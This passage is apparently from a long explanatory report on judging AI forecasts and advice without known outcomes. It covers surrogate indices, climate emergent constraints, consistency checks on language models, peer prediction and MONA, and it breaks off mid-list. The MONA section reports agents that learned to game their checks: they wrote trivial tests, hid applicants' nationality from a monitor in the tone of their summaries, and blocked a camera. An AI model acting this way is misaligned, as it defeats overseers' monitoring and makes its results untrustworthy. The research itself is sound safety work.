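Searching for high scores doesn't always favor policies with harmful side effects. If such side effects were no more common among policies that raise savings a lot, the highest-scoring policy would still be a good choice on average. But there is often reason to expect them to be more common. Policies that raise savings by making people better off are limited by how hard it is to do so, and policies that raise only the measurement can score higher because they don't have that limit. Christiano's worry about easily measured goals, discussed earlier, applies to surrogates in this way.

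Athey and colleagues give an example from advertising. In data on informative advertisements, people who click are more likely to buy the product. Clickbait gets clicks from people with no interest in the product, so an evaluator who counts clicks will overrate the clickbait. Also measuring the time people spend on the seller's website would reduce the error. But a system trained on both measurements might find ways to keep people on the website without selling them anything.

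Developers could leave some early measurements out of training and use them only as a check. In the pension example, a sudden drop in visits to the doctor would be a warning. Developers could also estimate an upper limit, c, on the total size of all effects outside the surrogate. Athey and colleagues prove that if this limit is correct and comparability holds, the true effect is within c of the predicted one. A predicted effect of +1 is therefore certain to be an improvement only if c is less than 1. For the heart drugs, however, an estimate of c based on what doctors knew would have been far too low.

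### Early signals in recommender systems

Companies that recommend films or podcasts already use surrogates, because they want customers to stay for years but don't want to wait years to improve their software. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) discusses this problem for podcast recommendations. It cites evidence that optimising for listeners' engagement over 60 days can significantly improve the service. But waiting 60 days for each result slows learning, and a new podcast has no 60-day record. The paper's algorithm, a "bandit" that learns by trying different options, is meant to optimise for the long term without the wait.

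*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to estimate how an intervention affected customers' revenue over 18 months. The estimate made after one month was statistically indistinguishable from the one based on actual 18-month revenue. The researchers also used machine learning to decide which customers to target, but a rule trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the existing approach. Early data therefore helped predict later revenue, but maximising early revenue did not reliably increase it.

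*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) used a larger set of experiments, from Netflix, to compare the index after two weeks with the actual results after two months. The researchers assumed that Netflix would adopt every change with a significantly positive result. Of the changes that the index favoured, 79% also had significantly positive results at two months, but the index identified only 65% of the changes that did. The researchers estimated that Netflix would need to run about 53% more experiments to get the same gains if each lasted two weeks instead of two months, assuming the extra experiments were equally promising.

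These results are useful to a company that can run many experiments. But if the company wants to know whether subscribers will stay for five years, a result at two months is still an early measurement. The changes in the 200 tests also weren't selected for their scores on the index, whereas a system trained to maximise the index would search for unusual changes that score well.

Hidden differences between customers can bias the index even without such a search. People who love a service watch more and stay longer, so old data will show a strong link between viewing and retention. If an autoplay feature adds hours of viewing without making anyone love the service, the index will overestimate its benefit. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a worse case, called the surrogate paradox, in which short-term engagement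 rises while long-term retention falls. Statisticians are developing corrections, including one in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), but these require further assumptions.

### Emergent constraints on future warming

Climate scientists cannot build a surrogate index from old records, because they have no records of other planets that warmed. They use climate models instead. The models disagree about equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of CO2. If the models with high sensitivity also differ from the rest in something observable today, measuring it on the real Earth could show which models to believe. Scientists call this an emergent constraint. They fit a line across the models,

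sensitivity = a + b × observable

and then enter the value observed on the real Earth.

One proposed constraint uses the year-to-year variation in global temperature. The theory is that the processes that return temperature to normal after a random fluctuation also limit its response to CO2. Among the models of CMIP5, the generation before CMIP6, HadGEM2-ES had a high variability score of 0.26 and a sensitivity of 4.6°C, while inmcm4 scored 0.07 and had a sensitivity of 2.1°C.

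Constraints can be tested on new models that were not used to derive them. In *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020) applied 11 published constraints, none of them derived from CMIP6, to both CMIP5 and CMIP6 models. The relationship between temperature variability and climate sensitivity disappeared in CMIP6. For example, NorESM2-MM had a high variability score of 0.31 and a sensitivity of only 2.5°C, while CNRM-ESM2-1 scored 0.08 and had a sensitivity of 4.8°C.

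The table shows how much of the variation in sensitivity between models five of the observables explain.

| Observable | CMIP5 | CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|
| Year-to-year temperature variability | 31% | 1% |
| Error in rainfall over the southeastern Pacific | 33% | Under 1% |
| Mixing of air in the lower atmosphere | 41% | 16% |
| Cloud cover in the tropics compared with southern midlatitudes | 38% | 18% |
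| Response of low ocean clouds to seasonal changes in sea temperature | 5% | 62% |

Eight of the 11 constraints were statistically significant in CMIP5, five in CMIP6, and only three in both. The estimated ranges for climate sensitivity were 51% wider on average with the newer CMIP6 models. Still, five significant results are far more than chance would produce, so some of the constraints probably contain real information.

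The constraint based on low ocean clouds did best in CMIP6, but its performance depends heavily on which models are included. It explained 38% of the variation among the CMIP5 models from the original study that were still available. When Schlund and colleagues added 11 more CMIP5 models, it explained only 5%.

Chance probably explains some of the failures. Climate models produce thousands of quantities that a researcher could compare with sensitivity, but there are only a few dozen models. If someone tries 20 unrelated quantities, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant. Many models also share code, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent models would.

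Schlund and colleagues think that changes in the models also mattered. In CMIP5, most of the disagreement about sensitivity came from low clouds over subtropical oceans, and many constraints measured something related to those clouds. In CMIP6, clouds over the Southern Ocean became an important source of disagreement, and the old observables provided little information about them. As in the heart trial, the outcome depended on something that the early measurement didn't capture. The researchers recommend requiring a physical mechanism that scientists can verify independently. Even then, they would treat most constraints as evidence about a particular process, such as a type of cloud, rather than about total warming.

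A mechanism doesn't guarantee that a constraint will succeed. The temperature variability constraint did not, even though it had one of the stronger theoretical arguments. Scientists are still studying constraints of this kind with both generations of models, for example in *Finite-Response Complementarity in Fluctuation Constraints on Climate Sensitivity* (2026).

Constraints based on past warming avoid some of these problems, because global temperature reflects all the processes together. Schlund and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Tokarska and colleagues in which one such constraint gave similar results for CMIP5 and CMIP6. But this agreement doesn't show that the constraint is right about the Earth. If natural variability held down warming between 1981 and 2014, as Gyuleva and colleagues argue, the constraint would compare both generations of models with the same misleading record and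 give estimates that are too low.

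## Consistency and agreement as tests without an answer key

Backtests need past outcomes and surrogates need early ones, but an evaluator can sometimes find a mistake in a model's long-range forecasts as soon as the model makes them, by checking whether they contradict each other. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that the Arctic Ocean will be nearly free of ice in some September before 2040, and a 30% chance that this will happen before 2050. Every September before 2040 is also before 2050, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong, though the evaluator can't tell which.

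A consistency check tests whether forecasts on related questions obey the rules of probability. Anyone who knows those rules can apply it without knowing about sea ice. Evaluators can also compare answers from different forecasters and reward certain kinds of agreement. Neither method compares a forecast with what happens, so a forecaster can do well on both and still be wrong.

### Four checks on early models

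Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied four kinds of check to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models of the time:

- Negation: the chance that an event happens and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 100%.
- Paraphrasing: rewording a question should not change the answer.
- Monotonicity: some quantities can move in only one direction. The number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest cannot fall between 2028 and 2032.
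- Bayes' rule: P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A), because both sides equal the chance that A and B both happen.

For example, suppose a model gives a 30% chance that the United States will have a carbon tax by 2050, a 50% chance that US emissions will have halved by then, and an 80% chance that they will have halved if there is a tax. The chance of both a tax and halved emissions is then 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%, so the chance of a tax given that emissions halve must be 0.24 / 0.5, or 48%. If the model gives 20% instead, its forecasts are inconsistent.

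The researchers scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. The table shows how often this happened.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrasing | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 improved least on Bayes' rule, and Fluri and colleagues suggested that complex checks might keep revealing mistakes as models get better. Part of the contrast with negation comes from the scoring. A strong negation violation means that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to less than 80% or more than 120%. For Bayes' rule, the researchers took the square root of the difference between the two sides of the equation, so a difference of just over 4 percentage points counted as a strong violation.

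The researchers also told the models to write out the opposite question and answer both questions together. GPT-4's strong negation violations fell to 2.9%, but its strong paraphrasing violations rose to 17.3%, so fixing one kind of inconsistency did not make the model more consistent in general.

The same method can find mistakes made by systems that are far better than people. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program stronger than any human player. The program's estimate of who is winning should barely change after it plays the move it considers best. In one position, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but 0% after the move it recommended. Such large errors were very rare. Searching for positions that confused the program uncovered up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

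### Inconsistency as a betting profit

A violation of 0.2 on one of these checks is hard to compare with 0.2 on another. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures every violation in the same unit, the profit a trader could make from it.

If a forecaster has to accept bets at its own probabilities, a trader can exploit inconsistencies between them. For example, if the forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, the trader can bet against both and make money whoever wins. With fixed prices, the trader could repeat these bets for unlimited profit, so Paleka and colleagues assume that each trade moves the price. A trader who moves the price of an event from p₀ to p earns ln(p / p₀) if the event happens and ln((1 − p) / (1 − p₀)) if it doesn't. The arbitrage score is the largest profit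 that the trader can guarantee.

For a negation check, let a be the forecast that an event will happen and b the forecast that it won't. The score is:

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

If a is 0.5 and b is 0.6, the square roots are 0.447 and 0.548, which add up to 0.995 and give a score of about 0.01. To earn this, the trader moves the two prices to 45% and 55%. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.107 on the first price and gains 0.117 on the second. If it doesn't happen, the trader gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second. The profit is about 0.01 either way.

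Paleka and colleagues counted a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. A gap of the same size scores higher near 0% or 100%. For example, forecasts of 89% and 1% fall 10 points short of the 100% they should add up to, and they score 0.057. This is useful for testing forecasts of rare disasters, where the difference between 1% and 11% matters a great deal.

### Do consistent forecasters have better Brier scores?

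Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models, most of them both with and without an instruction to reason before answering. They used 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 generated from news articles, all with outcomes known by late August 2024. They then used language models to combine these into sets of related questions, such as A, B and "both A and B". Most of the tested models answered 5,000 sets, 500 for each of ten consistency checks, but cost limited one model to 50 per check.

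The researchers then calculated the correlation between forecasters' inconsistency and their Brier scores. A high positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The table gives the results for the arbitrage score.

| Check | What must hold | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Equivalent questions get equal answers | 0.57 | 0.13 |
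| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
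| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by the chance of each | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Only the conditional check exceeded 0.9, and only on the website questions. It also did fairly well on the news questions, so the high score was probably not just luck. The negation check was misleading on the news questions, where less consistent forecasters tended to be slightly more accurate.

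These correlations rest on at most 14 forecasters, because the researchers left out any that did worse than always saying 50%. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.62 could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.87. Several of the forecasters were also the same model with different instructions. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may just be better at both forecasting and staying consistent. But Brier scores correlated less strongly with errors on MMLU, the exam questions mentioned earlier, than with the combined checks (0.55 and 0.38 for MMLU). Consistency checks may therefore measure something about forecasting that a general test does not.

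The researchers also wrote 900 questions that resolve by 2028 and built 3,000 checks from them. They ran only GPT-4o on these checks, and it failed 49% of the negation checks and 66% of the conditional ones. Once the questions resolve, evaluators can check whether consistency in 2024 correlated with accuracy over three years. The correlations measured so far involve questions that resolved within a few months.

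These failure rates describe models from 2024, but researchers have since tested newer ones. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on real outcomes and ran it on the 2028 checks. Training reduced the average arbitrage score by 75% on the "and" check, 67% on the consequence check and 33% on paraphrases, but worsened it on negation. The training rewarded accuracy, so most of the improvement in consistency was a side effect. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measured arbitrage profits on stock market forecasts. Models differed more in consistency than in accuracy, and the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate. Even models that were consistent on simple questions did worse on questions with many logical connections. How the researchers asked for forecasts also had a large effect, so evaluators need to ask every model in the same way before comparing them.

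### Correcting inconsistent forecasts

If consistent forecasters are more accurate, developers might try to improve a forecaster by making it consistent. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks a model several related questions, finds the consistent prices that would be most profitable for the trader, and corrects the original answer to match. They applied it to GPT-4o-mini, repeating the correction up to four times. Lower numbers are better in every column of the table.

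| Correction, applied four times | Arbitrage score on the corrected check | Average over all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each correction improved results on its own check, but correcting negation more than doubled the average violation on the conditional check and made the forecasts less accurate. The other two corrections slightly improved both consistency and accuracy. Paleka and colleagues concluded that correcting one check does not reliably improve the others or the Brier score. The gain from paraphrasing may come mostly from reduced random error rather than logic, since that correction averages answers to differently worded questions. The researchers did not try all ten corrections together, which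 they estimated would have cost about $2,500 per question for four rounds.

This result is compatible with the trader's guaranteed profit, because the correction is guaranteed to improve only the total score of the two forecasts. In the example with 50% and 60%, it raises the total log score by 0.01 whatever happens. But if the event happens, the forecast for the event itself scores worse, because the correction lowered it from 50% to 45%. A correction can also spread a mistake to an answer that was right. Suppose a model correctly gives an event a 90% chance but misreads the opposite question and answers 40% instead of 10%. The correction lowers the accurate forecast to 79%.

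Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, also warn that adjusting forecasts only to make them consistent can reduce accuracy. They fine-tuned a second language model to reconcile the forecasts using the reasoning behind each one, and report that this improved both consistency and accuracy. None of the alternatives they tried improved both as much. In the example above, the reasoning could show that the model had misread a question, which would not be apparent from the two numbers alone.

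### Consistent and wrong

A forecaster can pass every check and be wrong about everything. Suppose one gives a glacier a 10% chance of collapsing by 2050. It gives a nearby port an 80% chance of flooding if the glacier collapses and 10% if it doesn't. The other answers follow from the rules of probability:

- both events: 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%
- a flood: 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17%
- at least one of the two: 10% + 17% − 8% = 19%

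A trader could not make a guaranteed profit from these forecasts. But if the glacier collapses and the port floods, their Brier scores are 0.81 for the collapse, 0.69 for the flood, 0.85 for both events and 0.66 for at least one. All are far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. A second forecaster that gave the collapse an 80% chance and no collapse a 30% chance would fail the negation check, but its scores would be much better, at 0.04 and 0.09.

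Passing the checks means only that the forecasts could all come from a single set of probabilities. Running a climate simulation thousands of times and counting the results always produces such a set, even if the simulation models the physics of ice incorrectly. The world model in the sea-wall example, which gave a flood a 10% chance instead of 40%, could pass every check.

Rewarding consistency directly could teach a model to always answer 50%, which passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks. Paleka and colleagues suggest having a second system search for checks that the model is likely to fail. This would make the checks harder to game, but a forecaster with a coherent but mistaken view of ice sheets would still pass.

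### Peer prediction and the truth serum

Another way to score a forecaster before the outcome is known is to compare their answers with those of other forecasters. But paying people when their answers match gives them a reason to hide unusual evidence. Suppose two glaciologists each examine different evidence about a glacier with a 10% chance of collapsing by 2050. Each expert's evidence looks worrying 80% of the time if the glacier is going to collapse and 20% of the time if it isn't. One expert sees worrying evidence and raises the chance of collapse to 31%. The chance that the other expert's evidence also looks worrying is still only 38%, so the first expert has a better chance of matching by answering "reassuring".

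Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a better rule, called peer prediction, in 2005. The evaluator turns each expert's report into a forecast of what the other will report, and scores that forecast. In this example, "worrying" becomes a 38% forecast that the other expert will say "worrying", and "reassuring" becomes a 22% forecast. An expert who has seen worrying evidence can expect a better (lower) Brier score for reporting it, 0.24, than for hiding it, 0.27.

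This works only if the evaluator knows all these probabilities, the experts share them and each expects the other to be honest. If both always say "reassuring", each scores 0.05, which is better than the average of 0.19 when both are honest, so they would benefit from agreeing to ignore the evidence. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes the experimental evidence on such methods as limited and mixed, with results that depend partly on whether this kind of agreement is possible.

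The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, does not require the evaluator to know the probabilities. People answer a question and also predict how many others will give each answer. The main part of their score is:

ln(actual share giving your answer / predicted share)

The predicted share is an average (a geometric mean) of everyone's predictions. Suppose 30% of experts say the glacier will collapse, but everyone had predicted that 20% would say so. Those who said yes get ln(0.30 / 0.20), or 0.41, and those who said no get ln(0.70 / 0.80), or −0.13. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

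The rule gives higher scores to answers that are more common than people predicted. Honest answers score best if the group is large and its members start from the same background beliefs and treat their own opinions as evidence about what others think. Someone who believes the glacier will collapse then expects that view to be more common than others predict. But a surprisingly common answer can be false. If many experts have privately read the same mistaken study, they can score well by repeating its conclusion.

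### Predicting other forecasters

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) ask forecasters to predict other forecasters' forecasts and score them on how close they come. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a blog post about the method, explains why this might produce accurate answers: if every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural choice for all of them.

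Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring by randomly assigning forecasters to different scoring rules. Those predicting other people's forecasts were as accurate as those scored on actual outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. This is direct evidence that reciprocal scoring can work without reducing accuracy. But the researchers could measure accuracy only on questions whose outcomes they learned, and forecasters may have a clearer idea of what an accurate answer looks like for those questions than for questions about 2100.

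This rule rewards honesty only if forecasters expect the others to reach the same conclusion. Someone who thinks the glacier has a 40% chance of collapsing, but expects everyone else to say 20%, gets the best score by saying 20%. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters never came to agree about AI. A participant who understood the other group could have predicted its forecasts well while believing they were badly wrong.

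*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), by Tetlock and co-authors, proposes using the same kind of score to judge which explanations are insightful and which policies would reduce a risk. Forecasters would predict how others rate each explanation or policy. This could help evaluate advice, since the outcomes of the options not taken can never be observed, but it would still reward guessing other people's opinions well.

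### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan and colleagues designed a market that never needs an outcome. Forecasters take turns, and each sees all the earlier forecasts. After every turn, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few forecasters get a flat fee. Each of the others is paid for moving the forecast closer to the final one:

payment = r ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

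Here q₀ is the previous forecast, q is the forecaster's own, and r is the final one. Someone who raises the forecast from 30% to 50% earns 0.17 if the market closes at 60% and loses 0.08 if it closes at 30%. If everyone repeats the same number, only those with a flat fee earn anything, so this method doesn't reward empty agreement, whereas simple peer prediction does.

A forecaster might still try to mislead the people who come later. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy, provided that others are honest and enough people with independent evidence follow, because their later evidence outweighs any attempt to influence the final forecast. For evidence as strong as the glaciologists', the researchers' formula implies that 21 later forecasters are enough to bring an honest forecaster's expected value for the final forecast within one percentage point of that person's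 own belief. With weaker evidence, where worrying signs appear in 60% of cases that end in collapse and 40% of those that don't, the number rises to 149.

The proof assumes that forecasters are fully rational, start from the same beliefs and have evidence that is independent given the outcome. Srinivasan and colleagues report no experiment and call testing the market the most important next step. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, considers the design closer to peer prediction than to a normal market. It is more critical of settling an ordinary market at its own final price, because nothing then ties the price to the real outcome. In one case, traders correctly predicted 75% of the results of scientific replications, and the organisers settled the market on final prices because the replications were taking too long. The review points out that this accuracy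 is not evidence for the method, because the traders had expected to be paid on real results.

### When the judges are copies

An evaluator could run any of these methods cheaply with language models in place of people. But a thousand copies of one model don't have a thousand independent pieces of evidence, because they share training data and, unless they can search separately, use the same sources.

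The formula for correlated questions also applies to judges. If the errors of ten copies of a model have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their forecasts is equivalent to averaging 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent forecasts. Adding more copies can never raise this above 1.25.

In a self-resolving market, copies can also become more confident for no good reason. Suppose three copies have read the same worrying article about the glacier, and each treats the previous forecasts as new evidence. The first raises the chance of collapse from 10% to 31%, the second raises it to 64%, and the third to 88%. The payment rule rewards the first two because they moved the forecast towards its final value. If the copies accounted for having the same evidence, they would all stay at 31%, and the market would have gathered no more information than a single forecaster.

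Using models from different companies helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. In the deliberation experiment described earlier, different models slightly improved one another's forecasts. But companies train their models on much of the same text, including IPCC reports. Developers can estimate how much the models' errors overlap by comparing their forecasts on resolved questions. This could understate the overlap in forecasts for 2100, because a shared misunderstanding of ice sheets may never affect forecasts for next year.

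Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement. If two copies of a model are given the same evidence, and one estimates a 20% chance that a glacier will collapse while the other estimates 60%, an evaluator knows that at least one estimate is unreliable. If both estimate 20%, they may have made the same mistake.

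## Judging the reasoning instead of the result

If two copies of a model agree about a glacier because they share a mistake, an evaluator may be able to find the mistake by examining the reasoning behind their forecasts. This process feedback doesn't require knowing the outcome, but doing it well can take an enormous amount of work.

### What a thorough check costs

The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, which supplied the sea-level ranges in the opening example, shows how much work a thorough assessment can take. The IPCC called for author nominations in September 2017 and published the report almost four years later. Its 234 authors, all volunteers, came from 64 countries and assessed more than 14,000 publications. According to the IPCC's summary, 1,891 experts and 47 governments sent 78,007 comments on the drafts, about 333 for each author. Government delegates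 then spent two weeks agreeing on a short summary line by line, as Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A* describes.

A rater usually has a few minutes to judge an answer. *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) timed people with climate-related degrees as they rated short answers from language models. Judging one quality of an answer, such as its accuracy, rarely took more than a minute. The instructions allowed raters to look something up quickly, but told them to choose "I don't know" rather than do further research. Skimming 14,000 papers for ten minutes each would take about 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

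Raters can save most of that time by relying on the IPCC's conclusions, but only for questions that the IPCC has answered. Its report covers publications available by 31 January 2021, so raters can't use it to check claims that rest on newer research about ice sheets. It also doesn't specify how high a particular city should build its sea wall.

### Rewarding the steps of a long task

Ought, an organisation that worked on AI tools for research, makes a general case for process feedback in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. In the process-based systems it describes, developers break a task into parts that people can understand, then supervise the reasoning in each part, whereas developers of outcome-based systems train the whole system at once on its final results. Ought wanted to use the process-based approach for tasks such as long-range forecasting and policy decisions, where developers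 have no outcomes to train on.

For pension advice, one part of a process-based system might estimate how long people will live, another how a higher retirement age affects employment, and another how much workers would need to contribute. Raters could check each part separately. An outcome-based system would instead adjust everything together to raise a measured result, such as people's savings after two years. It could learn to exploit flaws in that measure, which is Ought's other reason for preferring process-based systems.

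Developers can also combine the two approaches. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), a section of the same post, describes a business adviser that learns to propose actions people consider good in advance. A separate model that predicts long-term results chooses only between proposals that look about equally good. In the earlier pension example, a system that maximised predicted savings always chose a policy that pushed people to skip medical care. If reviewers had noticed this and rejected such policies first, the predictor could not have chosen them.

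Training an entire system on a measured result will usually improve that result, so companies that compete on it have a reason to abandon process feedback, which supervises the parts separately. Without that supervision, a part labelled "life expectancy" may output whatever number helps the system score well instead of an estimate of life expectancy.

People can also approve of bad reasoning for a long time. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. Physicists abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. A rater in 1880 would probably have marked down an argument that left out the aether.

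### Training that looks one step ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a form of process feedback for AI agents that work through several steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. At the first step, training maximises

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at step 1, r₂ the reward at step 2, and so on. As before, γ gives later rewards less weight. An agent can therefore learn to take an action at step 1 only because it makes a high reward possible at step 5, even if nobody understands the plan.

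MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At the first step, it maximises only

r₁ + a₁

where a₁ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer looks ahead, but the training doesn't. Whatever happens at step 2 has no effect on the reward for step 1.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program and is scored on passing those tests. At step 1, the overseer checks whether the tests are correct but not whether they are thorough, so thorough and trivial tests both score 0.9. At step 2, the agent can expect to score 0.5 with thorough tests and 1.0 with trivial ones. If γ is 1, ordinary training adds the two scores, which gives 1.4 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA leaves the step 2 score out when it trains the agent on step 1. Both kinds of test then score 0.9, and the agent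 has no reason to prefer trivial ones.

Farquhar and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. They told it to write incorrect solutions at first, because it was already good at such problems and they wanted room for improvement. They then trained it ten times with each method, using the same rewards for both. With ordinary training, the model wrote trivial tests and programs that scored well on them but did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. With MONA, it scored lower in training but wrote better programs. The model tried trivial tests during training with both methods, but only ordinary training taught it to keep writing them.

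In another experiment, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had generated the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the agent scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The agent had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. For example, it described an English teacher's finances more critically than a Welsh teacher's identical finances. With MONA, the agent scored about as well as was possible without using nationality.

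The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Agents trained to look many steps ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then score with both, but the MONA agent did not. With less accurate approval from the overseer, the agent had to look further ahead to do well, but the researchers could still find a setting that avoided cheating.

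These tasks were short and artificial, and the researchers knew what a good result looked like. The experiments show that MONA can remove an incentive to cheat over several steps, but they don't test whether an overseer can give useful approval when the result is decades away.

### What MONA gives up

MONA also discourages good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. In a 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, the program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future systems whose strategies people may be unable to check, since accepting weaker performance could be worthwhile in those cases. They don't recommend it for current systems.

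MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step. A chatbot that tells users what they want to hear can earn approval immediately, and MONA will reinforce that behaviour. Developers therefore need to make each step small enough to judge accurately. But that is hard for advice on whether to raise the retirement age, which may be a single step whose effects last for decades.

The overseer can take time and get help before giving approval. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could use a prediction market or commission an entire research project, even one that takes far too long to guide an agent while it works. But more help can bring new problems. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score and drive up the approval without anyone telling the overseer why.

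Approval also has to come from a prediction rather than from observed results. When the researchers based approval on decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from the summaries, the agent went back to hiding nationality in the summaries. The hindsight training for shopping chatbots, RLHS, does use simulated results and reduced bad advice, but it addresses a different problem. RLHS makes it harder to win approval by raising false hopes in one conversation, while MONA removes the reward for setting up a trick that succeeds later.

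Neither method can make the overseer's beliefs about the climate more accurate. If the overseer in the earlier sea-wall example underestimates the flood risk, MONA will train an agent to recommend the low wall, even though the overseer understands every step of the plan.

### Sea level in 2100, part by part

Breaking a sea-level prediction into parts, called decomposition, may make it easier for a rater to judge. The table shows how this could work for the model's answer of 0.6 m.

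| Part | What a rater can check now | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Whether the answer names a scenario and uses the right figures for it | What governments, companies and households will do |
| Warming | Whether the warming for a given forcing fits past observations | Whether clouds and oceans will respond in the same way when the planet is hotter |
| Ocean expansion | How much sea water expands as it warms, and whether the arithmetic is right | How much heat the ocean will take up by 2100, and at what depths |
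| Ice loss | Recent losses, and whether the answer reports studies of them correctly | How fast the ice sheets will break up |

A projection question specifies the scenario, so the rater doesn't have to predict emissions. The checks in the middle column can also catch plain mistakes, such as counting the same melting glacier twice, but the hardest judgment can matter more than all the others combined.

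Suppose the typical errors in a prediction of sea level rise are 0.03 m for ocean expansion, 0.03 m for glaciers, 0.02 m for water stored on land and 0.30 m for ice sheets. If these errors are independent, the typical error of the total is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 0.304 m. Eliminating the three smaller errors would reduce it only to 0.300 m. A rater could therefore confirm most of the steps in the answer and learn very little about how accurate the total is.

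Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing decomposition methods assume a person can judge each part clearly and correctly. But experts may disagree about some parts. Decomposition is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, and for difficult research tasks it's unknown how often that is true. For example, how fast the ice sheets will break up is a narrower question than how far the sea will rise, but it may not be easier to answer.

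### Arguing over the ice

In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. If one system makes a false claim, the other can attack the weakest step behind it, and the argument narrows until the judge has only one small point to settle instead of having to check everything.

Suppose one system defends the estimate of 0.6 m and the other argues that it is too low. They agree about emissions, warming and ocean expansion but disagree about ice. The critic claims the estimate relies on a study of a glacier that has since started to retreat faster. The defender replies that newer measurements show no change. The judge can look up those measurements in a few minutes, far less time than it would take to review all the research on Antarctica.

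The debate could also narrow to a question that nobody can look up, such as whether a process seen on one glacier will spread to others by 2080. The judge would then have to guess, and might favour the system with the more convincing style. Debate helps most when a wrong answer depends on at least one step that the judge can recognise as wrong, but a coherent, mistaken account of how ice behaves may contain no such step.

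Probabilistic reasoning is also difficult to judge because one error may not make the whole argument fail, as it would in a mathematical proof. A forecast may rest on 20 pieces of weak evidence, and a critic who discredits one has shown only that the forecast should change a little. The judge needs to know how much, which depends on how the pieces of evidence relate to each other.

### When five errors line up

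Suppose an answer estimates an ice sheet's contribution to sea level by multiplying five numbers:

- total CO2 emissions
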